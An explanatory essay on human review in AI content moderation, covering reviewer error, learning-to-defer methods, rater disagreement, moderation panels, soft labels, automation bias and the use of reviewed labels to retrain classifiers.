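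Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* says that the company flags ordinary users' conversations for review when the users identify themselves as minors. *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions human review as an additional check on the models that grade Claude's answers before release, rather than as a way of reading flagged conversations after release.

According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company received about 52,000 appeals against account bans between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans on appeal, or roughly one for every 30 appeals. As with other appeals, this rate doesn't measure how many of the bans were wrong.

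None of these figures shows what share of the flagged conversations in ordinary Claude traffic a person reads. Zhang and colleagues' priority score suggests that reviewers see the most urgent ones first, but it doesn't show how far down the list they get. If they stop near the top, a serious flagged case with a low priority score would go unread.

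## Human judgement on borderline cases

Most calculations about review queues assume that the reviewer is always right, as Kivlichan and colleagues did with their simulated moderator, but real moderators often disagree. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, knew of only two studies that had measured this directly, both on large Reddit forums. Pairs of moderators who labelled the same comments disagreed on 23% of them in one study and 13% in the other. Moderators' labels differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 28% and 26% of cases, respectively.

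If each comment has one correct label, the moderators' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, as it is for two models. The minimum is therefore 11.5% in the first study and 6.5% in the second.

A reviewer who makes mistakes corrects some of the model's errors and adds new ones. Review therefore changes accuracy on the reviewed cases by the model's error rate minus the reviewer's. Andersen and Maalej's best classifier reached 99.4% accuracy after a perfect moderator had reviewed 24% of the texts. If the moderator got 7% of those texts wrong, accuracy would be 97.7%. The classifier had a 6% chance of being wrong on the last texts reviewed, so this moderator would make their labels slightly less accurate.

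### Whether people and models find the same cases hard

If reviewers make most of their mistakes on the cases the model is unsure about, ranking cases by uncertainty sends reviewers the ones they handle worst. There is some evidence that they do. Markov and colleagues cite work by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran in which a model trained on separate annotators' labels gave uncertainty estimates that correlated with real disagreement. *Dataset Cartography* similarly found the most disagreement on examples where the model gave the label a low probability.

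The match is far from exact, because a score of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Suppose every labeller calls one kind of message a violation and another kind harmless, but a classifier can't tell the two kinds apart. If they are equally common, the classifier gives all of these messages 0.5, although labellers agree on every one. It also gives 0.5 to messages like the one about the door, on which labellers split evenly. A model trained to predict disagreement could learn that the first two kinds of message cause none. Koshy and colleagues cite a proof by Raghu and colleagues that predicting disagreement directly is more accurate than calculating it from a classifier's score.

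Venire, a system by Koshy and colleagues, predicts how each member of a moderation team would vote on a case and recommends a panel when the predicted votes are split. In a simulation on a large public toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, in which paid online workers applied a rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView, 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this. Disagreement was therefore fairly concentrated in the first dataset. In the second, either it was much less concentrated or there was too little data for the model to learn which cases would cause disagreement.

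### Why the most uncertain case may not be the best one to send

Suppose a reviewer has time for one of these three messages:

| Message | Model's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous to everyone | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Slang that the reviewer knows | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Dialect that the reviewer misreads | 30% | 40% | −10 points |

The slang message is the best choice for review, although ranking by uncertainty puts it last and the ambiguous message first. The message in dialect shouldn't go to this reviewer at all.

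Reviewer error also narrows the review band. With penalties of 50 for a missed violation, 5 for a wrong block and 1 for a review, the band was 0.02 to 0.80 for a perfect reviewer. It shrinks to about 0.03 to 0.25 if the reviewer misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages. For a message that scores 0.50, the expected penalty is 2.5 if the system blocks it and 6.1 if it goes to this reviewer, because the reviewer may let a real violation through. The message about the school photo, at 0.03, now falls just below the band.

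### Learning to defer

Researchers call it learning to defer when a system learns from both the model's errors and the reviewer's which cases to pass on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, started from the older reject option, in which a classifier pays the same penalty for every case it declines to decide. They replaced part of that penalty with the loss from the reviewer's actual decision:

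total loss = Σ [(1 − d) × model's loss + d × (reviewer's loss + cost of a review)]

Here d is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for a perfect reviewer. The approaches differ when the reviewer is weaker on some cases. In one of their examples, a doctor is even worse than an uncertain model at recognising an unpigmented type of melanoma, so the model should decide those cases.

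They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second classifier with information the first one lacked as the reviewer. In one test, they flipped the reviewer's answers 30% of the time for younger defendants or for male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer sent the reviewer fewer cases from the affected group. On the defendant data, it was more accurate than the fixed-penalty version at every deferral rate, and the best combination of model and reviewer was more accurate than either alone. A pair of thresholds on the score couldn't have adjusted for the reviewer's errors in this way, because the score doesn't show which group a case belongs to.

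Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule for minimising errors when reviews are free: defer if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's top class. To learn it, they add a "defer" output to the classifier, alongside the outputs for the classes, and make all the outputs sum to 1. For each training example the loss is

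−ln(output for the correct class) − ln(output for "defer"), with the second term only if the reviewer was right

Every example trains the classifier, and those the reviewer got right also raise the "defer" output. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at fixed values. The ambiguous message in the table goes to the reviewer, with outputs of 0.33 and 0.27 for the two classes and 0.39 for "defer". The slang message also goes to the reviewer, with outputs of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.49.

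A team with limited time also needs to know which messages to review first. Dividing the network's top class output by one minus its "defer" output gives the classifier's chance of being right, and dividing the "defer" output by the same amount gives the reviewer's. For the slang, these chances are 0.80 and 0.98. The difference is the 18-point gain from review, so the team can use the same network to order its queue, provided that the outputs are well calibrated.

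Training the classifier and the routing together also lets a small classifier concentrate on the cases the reviewer is bad at. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew only five of ten classes, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when separate networks estimated the model's and the reviewer's chances of being right. On 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, with a simulated reviewer who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English, the accuracies were much closer, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

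In the tweet experiment, the classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The simulated reviewer in one test had a gap of only 3 points. But when separate confidence estimates decided whether the classifier or the reviewer handled each tweet, the gap for the whole system was 45 points. This could happen if the reviewer corrected most of the false alarms on one group while the classifier kept deciding the other group's cases. A fair reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee a fair system, and a developer has to check error rates by group after routing.

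### The reviewer data it needs

Learning to defer requires two labels for each training example: the correct one and the one the reviewer gave. Ordinary moderation logs contain only the reviewer's label. If a developer treats that label as correct, the reviewer's measured error rate is zero and the method reduces to using the fixed penalty for deferring.

A sample with independent second labels solves this, but it has to be large enough to show where the reviewer is weak. If a reviewer errs on 10% of some kind of message, 100 double-checked examples of that kind estimate the error rate give or take three percentage points. Covering twenty kinds of message would take 2,000 examples. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many reviewers, arguing that people tend to share weaknesses.

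Mozannar and Sontag tried to reduce the number of reviewer labels needed for training. They used CIFAR10H, which has labels from about 50 people for each of 10,000 small photographs, and simulated a reviewer by picking one person's label at random for each picture. This reviewer was 95.2% accurate overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. They trained a model on reviewer labels for only 5,000 pictures to predict when the reviewer would be wrong, then used its predictions for 50,000 others. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for one that used separate estimates. However, it sent 48% of the pictures to the reviewer and the other sent 21%, so the comparison doesn't show which is better for the same amount of reviewing.

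Later research has extended the method to teams. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) trains a classifier together with a router that can choose one or more reviewers. Training gives more weight to reviewers who were right on similar cases, and the method can account for reviewers' different fees or limit how many people see each case. The researchers collected labels for offensive language from online workers and recorded which worker gave each label, which most datasets of this kind leave out. Their method beat the classifier alone and two earlier ways of assigning tasks to workers. Labels from real workers are better evidence than simulated ones, although professional moderators may have different weaknesses.

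*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the loss from Mozannar and Sontag, and several extensions of it, lack a property called realizable H-consistency. This means that minimising the loss might not find a classifier and a router that together make no mistakes, even if the chosen type of network could represent them.

### Asking analysts how sure they are

Reviewers can also report their uncertainty. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes work with ten security analysts at a financial company who looked for emails in which employees might be leaking data. For privacy reasons, the analysts saw subject lines, file names and sender details, but not the messages. A separate team with full access supplied the correct labels.

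The idea was to label emails on which the model was uncertain and the analyst was not. Chung and colleagues describe this as model uncertainty minus analyst uncertainty, but their formula adds a confidence term instead:

priority = α × diversity + (1 − α) × model uncertainty + expected analyst confidence

The weight α starts near 1 and falls as labels accumulate, so the early rounds favour variety. To estimate how confident an analyst would be in labelling a new email, the system uses the confidence ratings that the analyst gave to similar ones.

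Over ten rounds, models trained this way had an F1 about 10% higher than models trained using the same formula without the confidence term. But the analysts' labels were not significantly more accurate. Their confidence was significantly higher only in the first five rounds, and by the last round it was about 60% with either method. As the model learned, the emails it was still uncertain about were probably the ones that analysts also found difficult.

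Confidence may not explain the gain. For each unlabelled email, the term depends on the distance to a labelled email as well as on that email's confidence rating, and the distance can matter more. With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and the setting used in the study, an email at a distance of 0.1 from one labelled with low confidence (0.3) has a value of 0.94, while an email at a distance of 0.4 from one labelled with high confidence (0.8) has a value of 0.87. The formula therefore gives higher values to emails close to anything already labelled. A fair test would keep the distance and remove the ratings.

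Self-reported confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. The analysts who trained the better models gave more correct labels but reported lower confidence. Among the others, higher confidence tended to go with less accurate labels. A system that assigned work by these ratings would give the most to people who overestimate themselves, so Chung and colleagues recommend testing analysts' skill first.

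### More raters for each item

Collecting more labels and taking the majority, a common response to disagreement, does little to settle cases on which people are split. If 90% of all possible labellers would call a message a violation, a majority of three will call it one 97% of the time. If 60% would, a majority of three will do so 65% of the time, a majority of five 68% and a majority of fifteen 79%.

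Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, studied how to divide a labelling budget between more items and more raters per item. They simulated comparisons between two models, with 100 to 50,000 items and up to 500 raters per item, using datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. One, three or five raters per item were often too few for a repeated comparison to give the same result, and reliable results often needed more than ten. Extra raters mattered when the measure accounted for the spread of opinions, but extra items helped more if the aim was only to match the majority label. About 1,000 labels in total could be enough with the right division.

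These results concern test sets. It is impractical to have ten people read every message in a review queue, and a training set may well benefit more from another message than from a tenth opinion on one it already contains.

A team that decides labels by a majority of three can ask for the third opinion only when the first two labellers disagree. If they agree, a third can't change the majority, so the final labels are the same as if three people had labelled every message. At a disagreement rate of 23%, the team needs an average of 2.23 labels per message instead of three.

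Extra opinions can also make labels worse. In an earlier experiment by Chung and colleagues, five analysts jointly trained one model, which did worse than the models that three other analysts each trained alone. The group members could not discuss cases, and they agreed less as the rounds went on. This is weak evidence because there was only one group and three individuals, but it fits the finding that some analysts were much better than others.

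### Panels

Venire can recommend getting extra opinions on a live case. If the moderator accepts, the case stays in the queue until a set number of colleagues have voted, and the majority decides. In interviews, moderators expected the system to help newcomers in particular, by warning them before controversial decisions and reassuring them about easy ones.

A panel makes decisions more consistent, which matters to users who see similar posts treated differently, but it doesn't make those decisions more correct if most of the team misreads the rule. Koshy and colleagues measured consistency in simulations and then watched moderators from other communities use the system, so we don't yet know whether a busy volunteer team would keep up with the extra votes.

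### Labels that record the split

Developers can keep reviewers' disagreement in the training labels instead of resolving it. If seven out of ten reviewers call a message a violation, the training target can be 0.7 instead of 1. The usual loss is then lowest at a score of 0.7, whereas the majority label would push the score towards 1 however close the vote was.

A score of 0.7 from a model trained this way may mean that 70% of people would object, or that the model is 70% sure everyone would. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, avoid this ambiguity by giving one network two outputs, toxicity and expected disagreement. Conformal prediction then adds a measure of uncertainty to each. Moderators set the level of expected disagreement that triggers a review, so a comment the model confidently labels toxic can still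 go to a person if people are likely to disagree about it. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report that learning both tasks together improved performance and calibration compared with separate networks.

How reliable annotator disagreement is as a signal depends on who labelled the items. Villate-Castillo and colleagues note that careless labelling and missing information also make annotators disagree, and that these cases are hard to tell from real differences of opinion. They cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per item, which few moderation datasets have.

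### Clearer instructions

When labellers disagree because a rule is vague, the best remedy is to rewrite the rule. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions made annotators fall back on their own judgement, and that the model learned poorly from the resulting inconsistent labels. They therefore divided broad categories into narrow ones that overlap as little as possible. Hateful content, for example, has separate subcategories for calls for violence, derogatory stereotypes, neutral mentions of a group, and hateful remarks quoted for comment. Only the first two count as violations.

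They also held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous cases and cases where the outside annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagreed. The team then added definitions and examples to the instructions so that everyone could apply the same rule to later cases.

Audits by category supplied some of that material. For example, an auditor might check an annotator's work on hateful content and confirm eight of ten messages that the annotator marked as hateful. Of ten other messages that the model scored above 0.5, the auditor might consider nine hateful, five of which the annotator had marked. The annotator would then have 13 correct flags, two false alarms and four misses, which gives an F1 of 0.81.

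The number shows a problem with this category but doesn't identify the cause. If one annotator misses quoted threats, that person needs training, but if six miss them, the instructions are probably unclear. The audit also uses the auditor's reading as the correct answer, so it can't reveal a mistake that the auditors share. Markov and colleagues don't report how much agreement improved after the sessions, but they list detailed instructions and quality control among their main lessons.

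Changing a rule used to require relabelling the training data. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, says that this took weeks or months, and that interpreting the policy was always harder than handling the volume. The company he co-founded sells a system that takes the policy as part of the model's input, so an operator can edit the text instead of retraining the model. He says he took about an hour to build a filter for requests to undress real people in photographs. He hadn't tested it on a second dataset, and he has a commercial interest in the approach. He concedes that the approach may not suit highly subjective categories, where people can't agree on what the policy means.

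### Is disagreement an error?

All of these methods leave open whether a disputed message has a correct label. Auditors assume it does. This was reasonable in the email study because investigators could open the message and check.

For other content, the answer may depend on who is reading. Members of some groups use slurs among themselves that would be hateful from an outsider. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that disagreement about this kind of reclaimed language reflects people's social position and isn't noise. Markov and colleagues tried to make labels consistent, but they also acknowledge that majority votes can suppress the views of minorities. Recruiting more raters at random doesn't prevent this. If a group makes up 10% of raters, 59% of five-person panels will include none of its members, and on the remaining panels the other raters will usually outvote them.

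Some datasets now have enough raters to study such differences. In DICES, which Korn and Welty used, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. D3code has offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries.

Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning. As Koshy and colleagues describe it, the model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label a message, and the operator chooses whose views count. Suppose 20% of a group's members and 80% of other people would call a reclaimed slur hateful. In a crowd with 10% members, 74% would call it hateful. The figure falls to 50% in a jury with equal numbers from both and to 20% in a jury of members only, so the operator's choice of jury decides the result.

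But demographic groups explain only part of the variation. Gordon and colleagues found that adding annotators' demographic details to their identities did little to improve toxicity detection. Villate-Castillo and colleagues warn that people with the same background can judge very differently, and that demographic details are sensitive and often unavailable.

Both views are right about some cases. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on toxicity, sorts disagreements by cause and matches remedies to each. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that annotators of hate speech varied more on some aspects than on others, and suggests automating the judgements that vary least. A developer can get some idea of the cause by showing the same annotators the message again a few weeks later. Those who contradict themselves were probably careless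 or unsure. If each person gives the same answer as before and the split follows group lines, more training would only teach one group to apply the other's view. A platform may still decide to do that, because it must either remove the message or leave it up, but it should treat this as a policy choice rather than the correction of an error.

### Showing reviewers the model's score

A reviewer who sees that the model gave a message a score of 0.95 may agree without checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone errs on 10% of the cases in the queue, and the model errs on 40%. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer without thought in 30% of cases, the reviewer's error rate rises to 19%, and review lowers the error rate by 21 percentage points instead of 30.

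Keswani and colleagues mention two studies of people who worked with risk scores, neither on content moderation. In one, by Green and Chen, participants saw defendants' details and a model's estimate of whether they would reoffend, and rated black defendants as higher risk than the model had. In the other, staff at a child protection hotline often recognised when a tool's risk assessment was wrong. People in these settings didn't simply copy the score, but the first study suggests that their changes can add bias. Neither result shows how much the score influenced their judgement, which would require comparing similar people who did and didn't see it.

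Venire hides panel votes from moderators who haven't voted yet so that colleagues don't influence each other. However, moderators can see the model's forecast of how the team will vote, which could also influence them. In the hard-example mining project where reviewers confirmed or rejected the model's top answer, they couldn't judge independently. A platform can measure the model's influence by hiding its score on a random tenth of cases and checking how much more often reviewers agree with the model when they see the score. The cases with hidden scores also provide independent labels.

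### Returning reviewed labels to training

Each reviewed case can become a training example, but the moderator's decision can't always serve as its label. A moderator may remove a post for spam when someone else reported it for harassment, or leave up an insult because the thread is already closed. The record should include the rule applied, the reviewer's identity, the version of the policy and whether the reviewer could see the classifier's score. Models like Venire's can be trained with one label per message, provided the record shows who gave it. When the policy changes, the recorded version shows which old labels need to be reviewed again.

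If the score sways reviewers, the model's mistakes can come back as confirmed labels, and the next model will learn them with more confidence.

Reviewed cases also give a one-sided picture of the model's reliability, because the system gets no feedback on the cases it decides by itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that passes some questions to experts and uses their answers to learn how accurate it is at each level of confidence. If the model is right 70% of the time at one level, there is a 34% chance that the first three answers the experts check are all correct. A simple system would then estimate the model's accuracy at 100%, stop asking for reviews at that level and never correct the estimate.

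Their method uses a cautious lower estimate instead. In a run of 50,000 questions, three correct answers out of three give a lower estimate of only 1%, so the system keeps asking the experts. A hundred out of a hundred give 88%. The method also takes the experts' queue into account, accepting more of the model's answers when the queue is long. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, this became essential once the experts could no longer keep up.

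Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. With real reviewers, the system would measure how often the model agrees with them, not how often it is correct. Agreement would be lower than the model's accuracy if the reviewers often make mistakes that the model doesn't, and higher if they tend to make the same mistakes as the model.
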